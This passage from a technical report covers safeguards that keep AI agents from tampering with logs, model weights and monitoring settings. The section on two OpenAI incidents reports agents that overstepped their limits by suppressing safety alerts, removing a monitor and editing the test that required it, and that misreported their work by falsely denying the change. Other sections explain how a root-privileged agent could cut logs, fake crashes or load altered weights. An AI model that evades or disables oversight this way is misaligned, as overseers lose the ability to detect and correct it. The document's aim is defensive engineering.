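A witness, which stores the log's length n and latest hash hₙ, solves the problem of the missing end more directly. Later, an investigator receives a log with m entries and calculates its hash at position n, written h′ₙ. The log passes if

m ≥ n and h′ₙ = hₙ.

In the three-entry example, the witness has stored the number of entries, 3, and the third hash, 71fb. The shortened log fails the first condition because it has only two entries, and the recalculated log fails the second because its third hash is 0be8, not 71fb.

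Each report to the witness contains only a 32-byte hash and an 8-byte count, not the entries themselves. A report every second comes to about 3.5 megabytes a day, compared with 88 gigabytes for the running example's log. Up to 2,000 entries would be waiting for the next report at any moment, or up to 7.2 million if reports were hourly.

A witness can detect a rewritten log at the next report if it stores the root of a Merkle tree and requests a consistency proof before accepting each new root. With an ordinary hash chain, the witness would have to check every entry since the last report, so in practice the rewriting might go unnoticed until an investigation.

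Machines can also act as witnesses for each other by recording each other's latest hashes in their own logs, as Schneier and Kelsey describe for two machines. An agent with root privileges on one machine could not change the copies on the others. This costs almost nothing in an organisation that already runs many agents. However, the same administrators may control all the machines, so a customer or regulator would still want an outside witness.

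No witness can reveal an entry that nobody made. That still takes a second record, such as a log of system calls.

### Right to History

Three agent systems from 2026 use these methods. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of every agent action on their own computers. In Zhang's system, PunkGo, agents submit their actions to a central program, which checks their permissions and adds each accepted action to a Merkle tree in Certificate Transparency's format.

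On a desktop PC, PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second, with a median delay of 0.7 milliseconds for reading and about 1.3 milliseconds for other actions. That rate is more than enough for tool calls but only a fifth of what the running example's system log would need. An inclusion proof in a log of 10,000 entries was 448 bytes, as the formula predicts. Producing it took 19 milliseconds, because the program first loads every hash in the tree.

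The same shortcut makes adding entries slower, and Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical. Zhang expects a personal agent to perform hundreds or a few thousand actions a day, so its log would take a month or more to reach that size. The log of an agent making one tool call every two seconds would reach it in 2.3 days. Zhang thinks loading only the hashes a proof needs could fix the problem.

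Zhang tested for tampering by recording five actions and then changing the third directly in the database. The third action's hash no longer matched, and its inclusion proof failed. This confirms that the tree can be used to detect a simple edit, but Zhang did not alter the stored tree in the test. Someone with root privileges could rebuild the tree to match the edit, and Zhang excludes that case. PunkGo can export signed tree roots for an outside party to store, but it had no such witness when Zhang published the paper.

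PunkGo also records what agents report having done. For a command, the agent supplies the exit code and the hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks only their format, so a false report would still receive a valid proof. PunkGo does not record actions that it rejects for lack of permission, although NIST, NSA and CISA advise keeping such records. Zhang argues that the system's "energy" budget, a limit on how much each agent can do, discourages repeated attempts. But in the design Zhang describes, PunkGo rejects a forbidden action before deducting any energy, so these attempts use none of the budget. Recording the rejections, which Zhang mentions as an option, would be safer.

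### The memory-integrity guard

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, protect a different kind of record, the stored memory of an agent that works through many tasks without supervision. Their system, LoopHarness, includes a memory-integrity guard that adds a secret key k and the entry's number j to the hash chain:

hⱼ = HMAC(k, j ‖ eⱼ ‖ hⱼ₋₁)

HMAC is a standard kind of message authentication code (MAC). After each round of work, the guard also makes a checkpoint that authenticates the chain's latest hash, its length and the system's safety counters. A shortened memory fails the check because its length no longer matches the checkpoint. The check can't detect the removal of entries added since the last checkpoint.

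Wu and colleagues prove that the guard detects insertions, changes, reordering and cuts, provided that the agent cannot access the key and the checkpoints are append-only. If someone could delete the newest checkpoints along with the newest entries, the shortened memory would match an older checkpoint and pass the check. The guard therefore still needs a write restriction, though only for a small amount of data. It also uses the same key throughout, so anyone who stole the key could forge old entries as well as new ones. Changing the key regularly and erasing the previous ones would protect the old entries.

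In 200 test runs, an attack on the agent's memory succeeded 96.0% of the time without the guard and never with it. This result does not measure the hash chain alone, because the guard also restricts which memories the agent can read back. Wu and colleagues designed the attack to target this part of their system and tested only one combination of models.

When the guard detects tampering, LoopHarness either restores the last good checkpoint or stops. Restoring a checkpoint is reasonable for an agent's memory, since the agent can continue from an earlier state. But restoring an execution log would discard the entries an investigator wants to examine, so the system should save the damaged log first.

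### halo-record

Brian Kuan's halo-record is a free Python package that records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. It links the records in a hash chain that uses no secret key, so a customer can check the log without the vendor's help. Its documentation, *halo-record*, specifies that the program takes a record without its own hash, adds the previous record's hash, puts the result into a standard form and applies SHA-256. The standard form is needed because two programs can write the same data with different spacing or order, which would change the hash.

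The documentation acknowledges that the operator, the organisation that runs the agent, can still delete the records of a bad day and repair the chain, or never record an action at all. halo-record can therefore report to a witness. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* points out that a witness run by the operator proves nothing to a customer. Kuan has a commercial interest in this argument because he plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, but the argument also follows from how a hash chain works.

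The package stores hashes and shortened, censored summaries of what the agent sent to its tools instead of the original text. This keeps most passwords out of the log, but it also means that investigators may only be able to confirm commands they already suspect. Neither the documentation nor the article gives speed measurements.

Other developers may adopt similar formats. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an internet standard for agents' logs that uses SHA-256 hash chains and optional digital signatures. A signature shows which key signed a record, but a signer who controls the whole log can also sign a rewritten version.

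### When a harmless fault looks like tampering

A failed check shows that the data are not what the checker expected, without showing why. Several ordinary faults produce the same result as an attack:

| Harmless event | Result of the check | Tampering with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| The power fails before the newest entries reach the disk | The log is shorter than the witness's count | Someone cut off the end |
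| The power fails halfway through writing an entry | The last hash does not match | Someone edited the last entry |
| The disk corrupts part of an old entry | The chain breaks at that entry | Someone edited that entry |
| The machine restarts and begins a new chain | Nothing connects the old chain to the new one | Someone removed the end of the old chain |
| An update changes which fields go into the hash | Every old entry fails | Someone altered the whole log |

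The documentation of *waxseal*, another logging package for agents, describes a production system in which the last case happened. The system's developers added fields to the hash without marking the change, so every old record failed the check and the system raised a mass false alarm. waxseal avoids this by checking each record using the format in which it was written.

Frequent false alarms make real ones easy to ignore. An organisation with 1,000 machines that each crash once a month has 12,000 crashes a year. If each crash caused an alarm and real tampering happened once a year, staff would have to investigate about 12,000 false alarms to find it.

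A system can prevent many of the false alarms that crashes cause by doing things in the right order. It should report entries to the witness only after the disk has confirmed that they are stored. A crash may then lose entries that the witness has not yet counted, but it cannot leave the log shorter than the witness's count. If the machine erases each key after use, it should store the entry and its authentication code before erasing the key. A crash between these two steps leaves one entry open to forgery, but in the reverse order it would lose the entry and leave a gap in the sequence of keys.

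After a restart, the first new entry should include the last surviving hash, to connect the two parts of the log. Schneier and Kelsey address a similar problem at the start of a log. If the trusted machine's reply never arrives, the logging machine records the failure and closes the log. Without this rule, an intruder could delete the whole log and blame a lost message.

An agent with root privileges can also crash or restart its own machine, so a crash does not rule out tampering. Investigators can compare the log with the physical host's record of the restart, which may show whether a power failure or a command inside the virtual machine caused it. If a rule automatically dismissed every alarm after a crash, an agent could easily hide missing entries by crashing the machine.

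### Combining detection with protected storage

Detecting that an entry was deleted does not recover it, because a 32-byte hash cannot hold the contents of a 512-byte entry. If the hash survives, an investigator can use it to confirm a guess at the exact text, but guessing a long command or a model's reasoning exactly is rarely possible. Kuan told Help Net Security that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. A hash chain with a witness might at least have shown how much was missing.

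Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and they point to write-once disks and paper printouts as ways to prevent it. Crosby and Wallach rely on extra copies to preserve the data.

Detection also works partly by deterrence. An employee who knows that tampering will be discovered may decide against it for fear of dismissal or prosecution. Nobody can rely on an AI agent to respond to such a threat, particularly if it deletes a log as a side effect of finishing a task. Blocking the change therefore matters more for an agent than for a person.

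A log on protected storage still needs hashes because administrators can erase the storage, its firmware may contain flaws, and outsiders would otherwise have to take the owner's word that the log is intact. Write restrictions protect the log from the agent. HardLog's device, for example, blocks every change to old entries that the monitored machine requests. A witness provides a check on the people who run the storage.

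In the running example, a Merkle tree adds a modest 12.5% to the log, about 11 gigabytes a day, because it has about two hashes (64 bytes) for every 512-byte entry. The log machine could build the tree, keep a second copy of the entries on write-once storage or on another machine with different administrators, and send the tree's latest root to an outside witness every second.

The two methods also complement each other when an entry is lost or altered. If one copy of the log has lost an entry, the other can supply it. If the two copies contain different versions of the same entry, an investigator needs the root that the witness stored to tell which is the original, because only the original will produce that root.

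## Keeping model weights from being overwritten

Finished weights are easier to protect than a log because nobody needs to add anything to them. However, a company usually has several copies of a model's weights, and not all are finished. Files in storage hold each released version. A server that runs the model copies those files into the memory of its accelerators (graphics processors or similar chips that do the calculations). Another copy may still be in training, which works by changing the weights.

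| Copy | Legitimate writes | What a restriction can block |
|---|---|---|
| Files in storage | One when a version arrives, and a deletion when its owner retires it | Everything else |
| Copy in accelerator memory | One when the server starts or switches models | Later changes to the weights, but not to the working data beside them |
| Weights in training | A change to most or all of the weights at every step | Changes to saved copies only |

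Suppose the agent in the running example has to test the software that loads its model. Its virtual machine then needs to read the 2 terabytes of weights but not change them.

### Read-only mounting

Before programs can open the files on a disk, the operating system has to mount it, which makes its files appear under a directory. If an administrator mounts the disk read-only, the kernel rejects every request to create, change or delete a file there, even from a program with root privileges. This costs nothing and prevents many accidents, such as a clean-up script deleting the wrong directory.

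Mounting the disk read-only is weak protection against deliberate overwriting, because anyone with root privileges can remount it with writing allowed or write to its blocks without going through the file system. The kernel itself may also write to the disk, since some Linux file systems complete interrupted writes during a read-only mount. For the agent in the running example, the host should therefore attach the disk to the virtual machine as read-only, so that the host, rather than the virtual machine's own kernel, refuses writes.

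### Write protection in the drive

The drive itself can also block writes. Most modern solid-state drives communicate with the computer through a standard called NVMe, which divides a drive into namespaces that appear to the operating system as separate disks. All writes to a write-protected namespace fail, according to ManKier's *nvme_id_ns_attr* (2026), a page of programmers' documentation. Its companion page, ManKier's *nvme_id_ctrl_nwpc*, lists four write-protection states, two of which are required on any drive that offers the feature and two of which are optional.

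| State | When the protection ends |
|---|---|
| No Write Protect | There is none |
| Write Protect | When the computer sends a command to lift it |
| Write Protect Until Power Cycle | When the drive loses power and starts again |
| Permanent Write Protect | Never |

Any machine that can send the right command to a drive can lift its ordinary write protection. A virtual machine with a simulated disk can't send commands to the real drive, but some hosts give a virtual machine direct control of a drive for speed, and the agent could then lift the protection. Protection that lasts until the next power cycle is stronger, because restarting a virtual machine doesn't cut the power to the drive. The host has to apply it again after every power cut, before the virtual machine starts. Permanent protection suits a version of the weights the company intends to keep, but nobody can reuse that part of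 the drive.

*NVMe write protection support* (Buloz, 2022), a message to a mailing list for NVMe developers, described a storage module with an electrical pin that blocks all writes while its voltage is high. When a program tried to write, Linux reported a "critical medium error", as if the drive were failing. In a reply with the same title, Hellwig (2022) said that the drive should report the namespace as write protected and notify the computer whenever the pin changes. Without clear reporting, staff who see a medium error may replace a healthy, protected drive with an unprotected one.

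### Signed lists of hashes

Write protection covers one device, but companies copy weights from machine to machine. A signed list of file hashes lets each machine check that the files it received are unchanged. The publisher calculates a hash for every file and signs the list with a private key stored elsewhere. Before loading the model, the receiving machine checks the signature with the matching public key, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.

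The list should cover every file that affects the model's output, including its settings and its tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works with. A changed tokenizer can make a model produce nonsense even when every weight is correct.

A processor core that hashes one gigabyte a second would need about 33 minutes for the 2 terabytes in the running example. Sixteen cores could finish in about two minutes if the drives could supply the data that fast. The larger problem is that if a program changes a file after the check but before the server loads it, the server loads the changed version.

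### Hash trees over disks and files

Linux can close this gap by checking each block of data as it reads it. *dm-verity*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a system that does this for a whole disk. The system divides the disk into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and combines their hashes in a Merkle tree. The tree has the same purpose as one for a log, but each node covers 128 hashes instead of two, because 128 hashes of 32 bytes fill one block.

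For the weights in the running example, the first level of the tree contains

2 × 10¹² ÷ 4,096 = 488,281,250 hashes,

which take up 488,281,250 × 32 bytes, or about 15.6 gigabytes. The higher levels are much smaller:

| Level | Hashes | Blocks needed to store them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 488,281,250 | 3,814,698 |
| 2 | 3,814,698 | 29,803 |
| 3 | 29,803 | 233 |
| 4 | 233 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |

The whole tree takes 15.7 gigabytes, less than 0.8% of the size of the weights. The root hash is the hash of the single block at level 5, calculated with a fixed extra value called a salt. Changing one weight changes the hash of its block, then one hash at each higher level, and finally the root hash. A trusted copy of the 32-byte root hash is therefore enough to check all 2 terabytes.

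That copy has to come from somewhere the agent cannot change, because dm-verity cannot otherwise distinguish genuine data from a substitute with its own valid tree. dm-verity itself also has to run outside the agent's control. If it ran inside the virtual machine, an agent with root privileges could bypass it by reading the disk directly. The host should run it instead and give the virtual machine only the checked disk.

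When a block fails the check, dm-verity normally refuses to return it. An administrator can instead have the system restart, halt, or record the error and return the data anyway. The last option is unsuitable for weights because the server would run with the altered data. A faster mode checks each block only the first time the system reads it. This detects changes made while the system was off, but not those made while it is running. A server usually reads each weight once per start, so skipping later checks would save little time.

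*fs-verity*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a similar system for single files that share a disk with data that must change. Once someone turns it on for a file, the kernel refuses all writes to the file's contents and checks each part of the file when reading it from the disk. But programs can still rename or delete the file, and a copy or restored backup is not protected. An agent with enough permissions could therefore replace the file with another of the same name.

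By itself, fs-verity detects only accidental corruption, according to its documentation. To detect a substitution, a trusted program has to get the file's hash from the kernel and compare it with a signed value. The kernel can supply this hash immediately, even for a very large file, because it has already stored the file's hash tree. The kernel can also check signatures, but root can add trusted keys to the list it uses. A dedicated disk with dm-verity is therefore the better choice for large weights, and the documentation also recommends dm-verity for read-only disks.

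Both systems detect changes but generally cannot undo them. dm-verity can repair limited damage if an administrator has stored error-correction data, and it checks the repaired blocks against the hash tree. A larger change stops the model from loading until somebody supplies a good copy. An agent that can write to the disk could therefore still cause an outage, so the drive should block writes as well.

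### Rollback

An old version of a model also has valid hashes and a valid signature. Suppose version 7 follows certain harmful instructions and version 8 corrects this. If someone restores the files and signed list for version 7, which security engineers call a rollback, every check described so far will pass.

The usual defence is a counter that can only increase, which stores the minimum acceptable version number, c. The publisher includes a version number v in the signed list, and the loading program accepts the weights only if the signature is valid and v ≥ c. Once version 8 is in service, the publisher raises c to 8, and the program rejects version 7. If version 8 proves faulty, the publisher can release the old weights again as version 9. The minimum cannot be in an ordinary file, because someone could restore an old copy of that file too.

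Many storage devices have a small area called a Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB), which accepts only writes that contain a message authentication code made with a secret key. SD Association's *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB)* explains that the host and the storage card share this key, so the feature is mainly for products that pair particular cards with particular hosts. The key is permanent once set, according to Arch Linux's *NVME-RPMB(1)*. An organisation should set it before an agent can access the drive, since otherwise the agent could set its own key.

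NVM Express (2024), the industry group responsible for NVMe, defines these writes in its base specification. A write to the drive's protected configuration block, which holds 512 bytes of security settings, works like this:

1. The computer reads the drive's current write counter, for example 41.
2. It prepares a request with the new settings, the number 41 and an authentication code calculated from both, along with the type of request, the address and the number of blocks.
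3. The drive checks whether the counter has reached its limit. If so, it refuses all further writes.
4. The drive recalculates the code with its own copy of the key. If the two codes differ, it writes nothing and records an authentication failure.
5. The drive also refuses any settings that would turn off protection of its boot partitions, which hold start-up software, even if the code is correct.
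6. If the request passes, the drive stores the settings and raises the counter to 42.
7. The computer asks for the result. The reply contains the new counter, a result code and the drive's own authentication code.

An agent that recorded this request and sent it again would fail, because the drive now requires 42. Replacing the 41 would not help the agent, because the authentication code would no longer match. Step 7 is essential because the drive reports that the command in step 2 completed successfully even if it wrote nothing. Software that skipped step 7 could wrongly assume the new settings were in force.

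Writes to the RPMB's general data area work similarly, so a publisher could store the minimum version there. But the drive doesn't compare new data with old, so anyone with the key could replace an 8 with a 7. The write counter is safer because even the key's owner cannot lower it. A publisher could make one write per release in an area reserved for this purpose and use the count as the version number. In either design, the key should be on the host or another machine, not in the agent's virtual machine.

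### The copy in memory

When a server starts a model, it often maps the weight files into main memory first, where the program can read them. The kernel can mark that memory read-only, which stops a faulty program from damaging the weights by accident. This is less useful against deliberate changes, because a program can usually ask the kernel to make its own copy writable, and anyone who controls the kernel can also make it writable.

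The hypervisor sets its own permissions for the virtual machine's memory, and the virtual machine's kernel cannot override them. The hypervisor could therefore block writes to the weights even if the agent had root privileges. Before the agent began work, the serving software would have to give the hypervisor the addresses of the weights.

Accelerators are harder to protect this way. Their memory also holds the working data for current conversations, which has to change with every word the model produces. The driver, the software that controls the accelerator, sets the permissions, so an agent that controls the driver can usually change the weights. A simpler solution is to run the model on a separate machine that accepts and returns text and has no command for changing weights.

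Restarting the server also removes any change to the weights in memory, because the server reloads them from protected storage. At 10 gigabytes a second, loading 2 terabytes takes 200 seconds. If the server restarted daily, a change could last at most a day, provided the loading software was intact.

### Attestation

People outside the server may also want evidence of which weights it loaded. Attestation provides this in the form of a statement signed by the hardware. It typically works as follows:

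1. The manufacturer puts a private key in a security chip, or in a protected part of the processor, where ordinary software cannot read it.
2. As the computer starts, each program calculates a hash of the next one before running it. The chip combines these hashes into one value, much like a hash chain, and software cannot set this value directly.
3. A checking program on another machine sends a random number.
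4. The chip signs the combined value together with the random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old statement.
5. The checking program verifies the signature and compares the value with the one it expects from approved software.

The computer's signed statement covers the weights only if the computer measures their hash. dm-verity makes that practical because the kernel can receive the 32-byte root hash in its start-up settings. If the computer measures those settings, the signed statement identifies all 2 terabytes of weights. The kernel still has to enforce the check, and the serving program must load its weights from the disk that dm-verity checks.

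Attestation covers what the computer loaded, so it does not reveal later changes in memory. It also depends on the chip's private key staying secret, and researchers have extracted such keys from Intel's SGX. Even so, a gateway could send users' requests only to servers that had recently passed the check, so a server that loaded unapproved weights would receive no requests.

### Memory errors

A write restriction cannot stop radiation or a worn-out memory cell from flipping a bit, because these changes happen without a write command. The effect depends on which bit flips. In bfloat16, a common format that stores each weight in two bytes, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could ruin the model's output.

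Error-correcting memory commonly adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the pattern of mismatches identifies it, and the hardware flips it back. If two of the same 64 bits flip, the hardware detects the error but cannot correct it. Three or more flips may go unnoticed. At this ratio, the 2 terabytes of weights need another 250 gigabytes for check bits.

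Error-correcting memory gives no protection against an agent with permission to write, because the hardware calculates new check bits to match whenever a program changes a weight through a normal write. Researchers have shown that software can sometimes also flip bits in memory it has no permission to change. Error correction makes this harder but does not always prevent it, so a server that runs for months should periodically check its weights against the stored hashes or reload them.

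### Weights in training

During training, an organisation can make checkpoints read-only, but not the live weights, which training has to change. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that the training program saves at intervals so that it can resume after a failure. The storage should accept each new checkpoint and refuse to overwrite or delete it until a set date. If a fault or an agent's action damages the live weights, staff can return to an earlier checkpoint, and investigators can compare the versions.

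With a common training method, each of these checkpoints needs about 12 bytes per weight, because it includes a more precise version of the weight and two running averages that guide later changes. One checkpoint of the trillion weights in the running example would take 12 terabytes. If the program saved a checkpoint every hour, and the storage kept all of them for two days and one a day for 90 days, the total would be about 1.6 petabytes. The organisation has to provide this space in advance. Otherwise, training would stop when the storage filled, and an agent maintaining the system would have a reason to look for old checkpoints to delete.

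Write protection preserves a checkpoint even if its weights are harmful, as they may be if an agent has altered the training data. A separate publishing program should therefore be the only one that can release a version. It reads a checkpoint, converts it into finished weights, confirms that the required people have approved that exact version, signs the list of hashes and copies the files to the serving storage. The training system can submit a checkpoint but has no credentials for the serving storage or the signing key. The publishing program can be short and follow fixed rules because it doesn't have to judge whether a model is good.

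Reinforcement learning complicates this division. Copies of the model attempt tasks, the training program adjusts the weights according to the results, and the copies then receive the new weights, sometimes every few minutes. The copies need a route for these frequent updates, but that route should not extend to the servers that handle users' requests.

### Chips with fixed weights

The strictest way to prevent overwriting is to build the weights into a chip. Taalas, a company in Toronto, introduced such a chip, the HC1, in February 2026. Its weights are in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory sets through the pattern of the chip's wiring, so no command can change them. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) reports that each HC1 holds 8 billion weights and uses about 200 watts.

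Taalas chose this design for speed and cost rather than security. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, its co-founder Ljubisa Bajic gives a speed of 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for each user in Taalas's own tests, nearly ten times faster than competing hardware. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reports that the chip maker AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to about $1.4 billion is conditional. AMD plans to use the technology alongside its graphics processors but has not said which products will include it or when (*AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*, 2026).

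The drawback is that nobody can update the model. The HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from mid-2024 that heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes as quite old by the standards of the field. Switching to a new model requires changing two metal layers of the chip, and Taalas says it takes two months to go from receiving the weights to having working cards. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw in the model, its operator has to work around it for those two months or switch the chips off. The first chip also stores each weight in only three or six bits, which Bajic acknowledges makes the answers somewhat worse. He expects the second generation's four-bit format to address this.

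At 8 billion weights per chip, the model in the running example would need 125 chips, which would use about 25 kilowatts in total. Taalas's next generation of chips should hold 20 billion weights each, reducing the number to 50. A company that released a new version every month would have to replace every chip each time, and each set would be two months out of date when it arrived. Fixed weights are therefore better suited to a small model with a stable task, such as a filter that checks other models' output.

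Even the HC1 allows some changes to the model's behaviour. It has ordinary writable memory beside the fixed weights, partly for low-rank adapters, small sets of extra numbers that adjust a model for a particular use. An adapter changes the effective weights from W to

W′ = W + BA,

where W is a table of weights and B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B and A could each have 65,536 numbers, together less than 0.8% as many. The chip protects W completely, but an agent that could replace B and A could still change the model's answers. Adapters therefore need signatures and version numbers too.

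### Ways around a protected copy

An agent can also change a model's behaviour without writing to the protected weights. If it can read them, it can copy them elsewhere and alter the copy. The serving system may find its weights through a setting that contains only a file path or model name. Anyone who can edit that setting can make the server load the altered copy, while the original remains intact and passes every check.

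The loading program should therefore refuse any weights or adapters, wherever they are stored, unless they have a valid signature and a current version number. An altered copy would then not load on that server, even if the agent changed the path to point to it. The agent must not be able to edit the program or its list of trusted keys, or it could approve its own copy.

Signatures on weights do not cover the text a model receives. A few sentences added to its standing instructions can change how it behaves in every conversation. Stored memory can have a similar effect, as in the attack Wu and colleagues tested. A publisher can sign the standing instructions along with the weights, since both change only with a new release. An agent's memory changes as it works, so it needs something like LoopHarness's memory-integrity guard instead.

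## Protecting monitoring settings and alerts

Write restrictions and hashes can only protect records that exist. If someone turns off the setting that makes the kernel log file deletions, later deletions will be missing from the log that HardLog's device preserves, and every hash will still match. Oversight also depends on monitoring settings, which are harder to protect than finished weights because people sometimes have good reasons to change them.

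The settings control four parts of oversight. Each part can fail while the other three still work.

| Part of oversight | Typical settings | Result if an agent turns it off |
|---|---|---|
| What the system records | Which machines and events the log covers | No entry exists |
| What the monitor examines | Which sessions it reads and what it treats as suspicious | Entries exist, but nothing checks them |
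| Who receives alerts | Names, channels and the severity that justifies contacting someone | The monitor finds a problem, but nobody hears of it |
| Where the results go | The storage location and how long to keep them | People may see an alert, but the evidence behind it disappears |

The recording settings need the strictest protection because staff can re-examine surviving entries but cannot record an event after it has happened.

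### Two incidents at OpenAI

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published reports under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* about unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. A report of 20 October describes two agents that weakened internal monitoring during ordinary coding work.

On 3 October, an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol was writing evaluation tasks from feedback employees had posted in Slack. A researcher had told it not to post anything in Slack while searching. When the monitor in the evaluation software stalled, the agent considered whether this instruction also covered automatic safety alerts. It first decided that the instruction did not cover them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). Its subagent, a second agent it had started to do part of the work, agreed and warned against silencing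 the alerts. The main agent then reversed its decision and had the subagent suppress them. The monitor kept recording findings, but no person received an alert, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

The other agent ran on GPT-6 Astra. A user had asked it to copy part of a reference program, and another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the work to a subagent, it softened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference. OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams explains in a post quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* that the reference had no monitor configured. Both agents took this as permission to remove the monitor from the user's code, and they also changed the test that guaranteed monitoring. When the user asked about the change, Astra replied, "I did not remove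 an enabled monitor from it", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. OpenAI says this was false. The company discovered the change on 6 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

OpenAI did not give either incident its highest severity rating, the only one that triggers an immediate alert to its security team, and no automatic system stopped either agent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company's interpretation that the agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission" to weaken the safeguards. OpenAI suggests that this may be "benign" over-persistence, which presumably means pursuing a task too stubbornly without intending harm.

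OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for why the agents read their instructions this way. The models may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may tend to evade this kind of monitoring specifically. To find out, the company plans to compare behaviour in paired tests, rerun the agents from the same point to see how they continue, and examine the models' internal calculations. The two incidents are little evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI gave the same warning about its first six reports, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

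Whoever designs a monitoring system can learn from the incidents without knowing the cause. Astra had an explicit instruction to leave the monitor alone, and the instruction lost its force when one agent passed it to another. An instruction is therefore no substitute for a write restriction. A second agent did not help much either. The Sol agent's subagent objected and then obeyed, while Astra's subagent reached the same wrong conclusion as Astra. (A reviewer that takes no orders from the agent might do better.)

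### How much activity the monitor covers

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August 2026. For internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as powerful, the reviewers estimated that 75% to 94% of traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to the news channel CNA.

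OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but neither of the organisations that reviewed its monitoring system has checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The reviewers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it, so coverage may have improved since.

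OpenAI had earlier put the unmonitored share of its traffic at less than 0.1%, according to IT Brief Australia. The reviewers' lowest figure for ineligible traffic is 60 times higher. The two figures may not conflict, since they may count different models, dates or kinds of traffic, but coverage figures are hard to rely on without knowing what they count.

Coverage also sets an upper limit on everything that follows. The chance that a harmful action leads to a response is

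P(response) = c × f × a × s,

where c is the chance that the monitor covers the action, f the chance that it then flags the action, a the chance that the alert reaches someone, and s the chance that this person acts on it. Suppose, for illustration, that f is 95%, a is 99% and s is 90%. With 94% coverage, about 80% of harmful actions would lead to a response. With 75% coverage, only about 63% would. These averages assume that harmful actions are as likely to be covered as any others. If an agent can influence which of its work the monitor covers, the average says little about the actions that matter most.

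### Settings outside the agent's account

Monitoring settings should be on a machine where the agent has no account, such as the log machine or the computer that runs the monitor. Agents seldom need to read these settings. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal coding agents can inspect the documentation and code behind some safeguards, and sometimes try to alter them.

In the running example, the virtual machine's kernel needs a copy of the recording settings to determine which system calls to log. The agent has root privileges, so it can change that copy. The physical host should therefore keep its own records of what it can observe directly, such as network connections and disk writes. If the host records a connection that the kernel's log lacks, the kernel may no longer be following its settings.

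People still need a way to change the settings, and the monitor has to distinguish their changes from an agent's. Digital signatures make this possible:

1. A person prepares the new settings on a machine that the agent cannot reach. A program there lists everything that the monitor would stop recording, examining or reporting.
2. Someone with authority signs the settings and a new version number, perhaps with a second person's approval if the change reduces monitoring.
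3. The monitor checks the signature and confirms that the version number is higher than the current one, so that nobody can bring back old settings.
4. The monitor writes the old and new settings to the protected log and then applies the change.
5. If any check fails, the monitor keeps the old settings and sends an alert.

The monitor should also keep using the last valid settings if the settings file is missing or damaged. Software that treats a missing file as "monitoring off" lets anyone who can delete the file disable monitoring.

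A simple rule can reduce the number of signatures. Let M be the set of events that the system records now and M′ the set it would record after a change. The system can accept the change automatically if

M ⊆ M′,

which means that everything in M is also in M′. If M contains tool calls and file deletions, a program could add network connections without a signature. It could not replace file deletions with network connections, even though the new set would be just as large. Guillotine treats isolation in a similar way, since its software can tighten the restrictions but only people can relax them. The rule does not suit alerts, because a program that added an alert for every harmless event would bury the important ones.

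### Monitoring added by the platform

Astra could remove the monitor because the monitoring integration was in the code it was editing, and it could also change the test that required monitoring. A platform, the system that starts and runs an organisation's programs, can instead attach monitoring to every program from outside, so the programs' own code contains no monitoring integration to remove.

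In the running example, the platform includes the physical host and its gateway. The gateway records every reply from the model before the harness receives it, no matter what code is in the virtual machine. The Vanguard USA reports that joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA also recommends sending agents' necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway.

Monitoring has to cover any programs and agents that an agent starts. OpenAI has seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched software with monitoring turned off, according to TechCentral.ie. To prevent this, only a launching service should hold the credentials for starting new machines or programs on the organisation's servers. Agents send their launch requests to this service, which attaches the monitor before starting anything. The request should have no field for turning monitoring off.

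A model provider can also do its own monitoring. OpenAI does this for software that uses its models through an API, and its *Misalignment monitoring* describes the limits. The monitoring is asynchronous, so an action may be complete before the system identifies a problem, and stopping the conversation does not undo the action. A provider also sees only the requests that reach its own models, so an organisation that uses several providers needs its own monitoring too.

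Monitoring a program from outside gives the platform less information about what the program is doing. The platform can record that a program sent 4 megabytes to another machine, but the record may not show whether the data were test results or customer records. Developers can add more detailed monitoring inside their programs, as long as removing it leaves the platform's monitoring intact.

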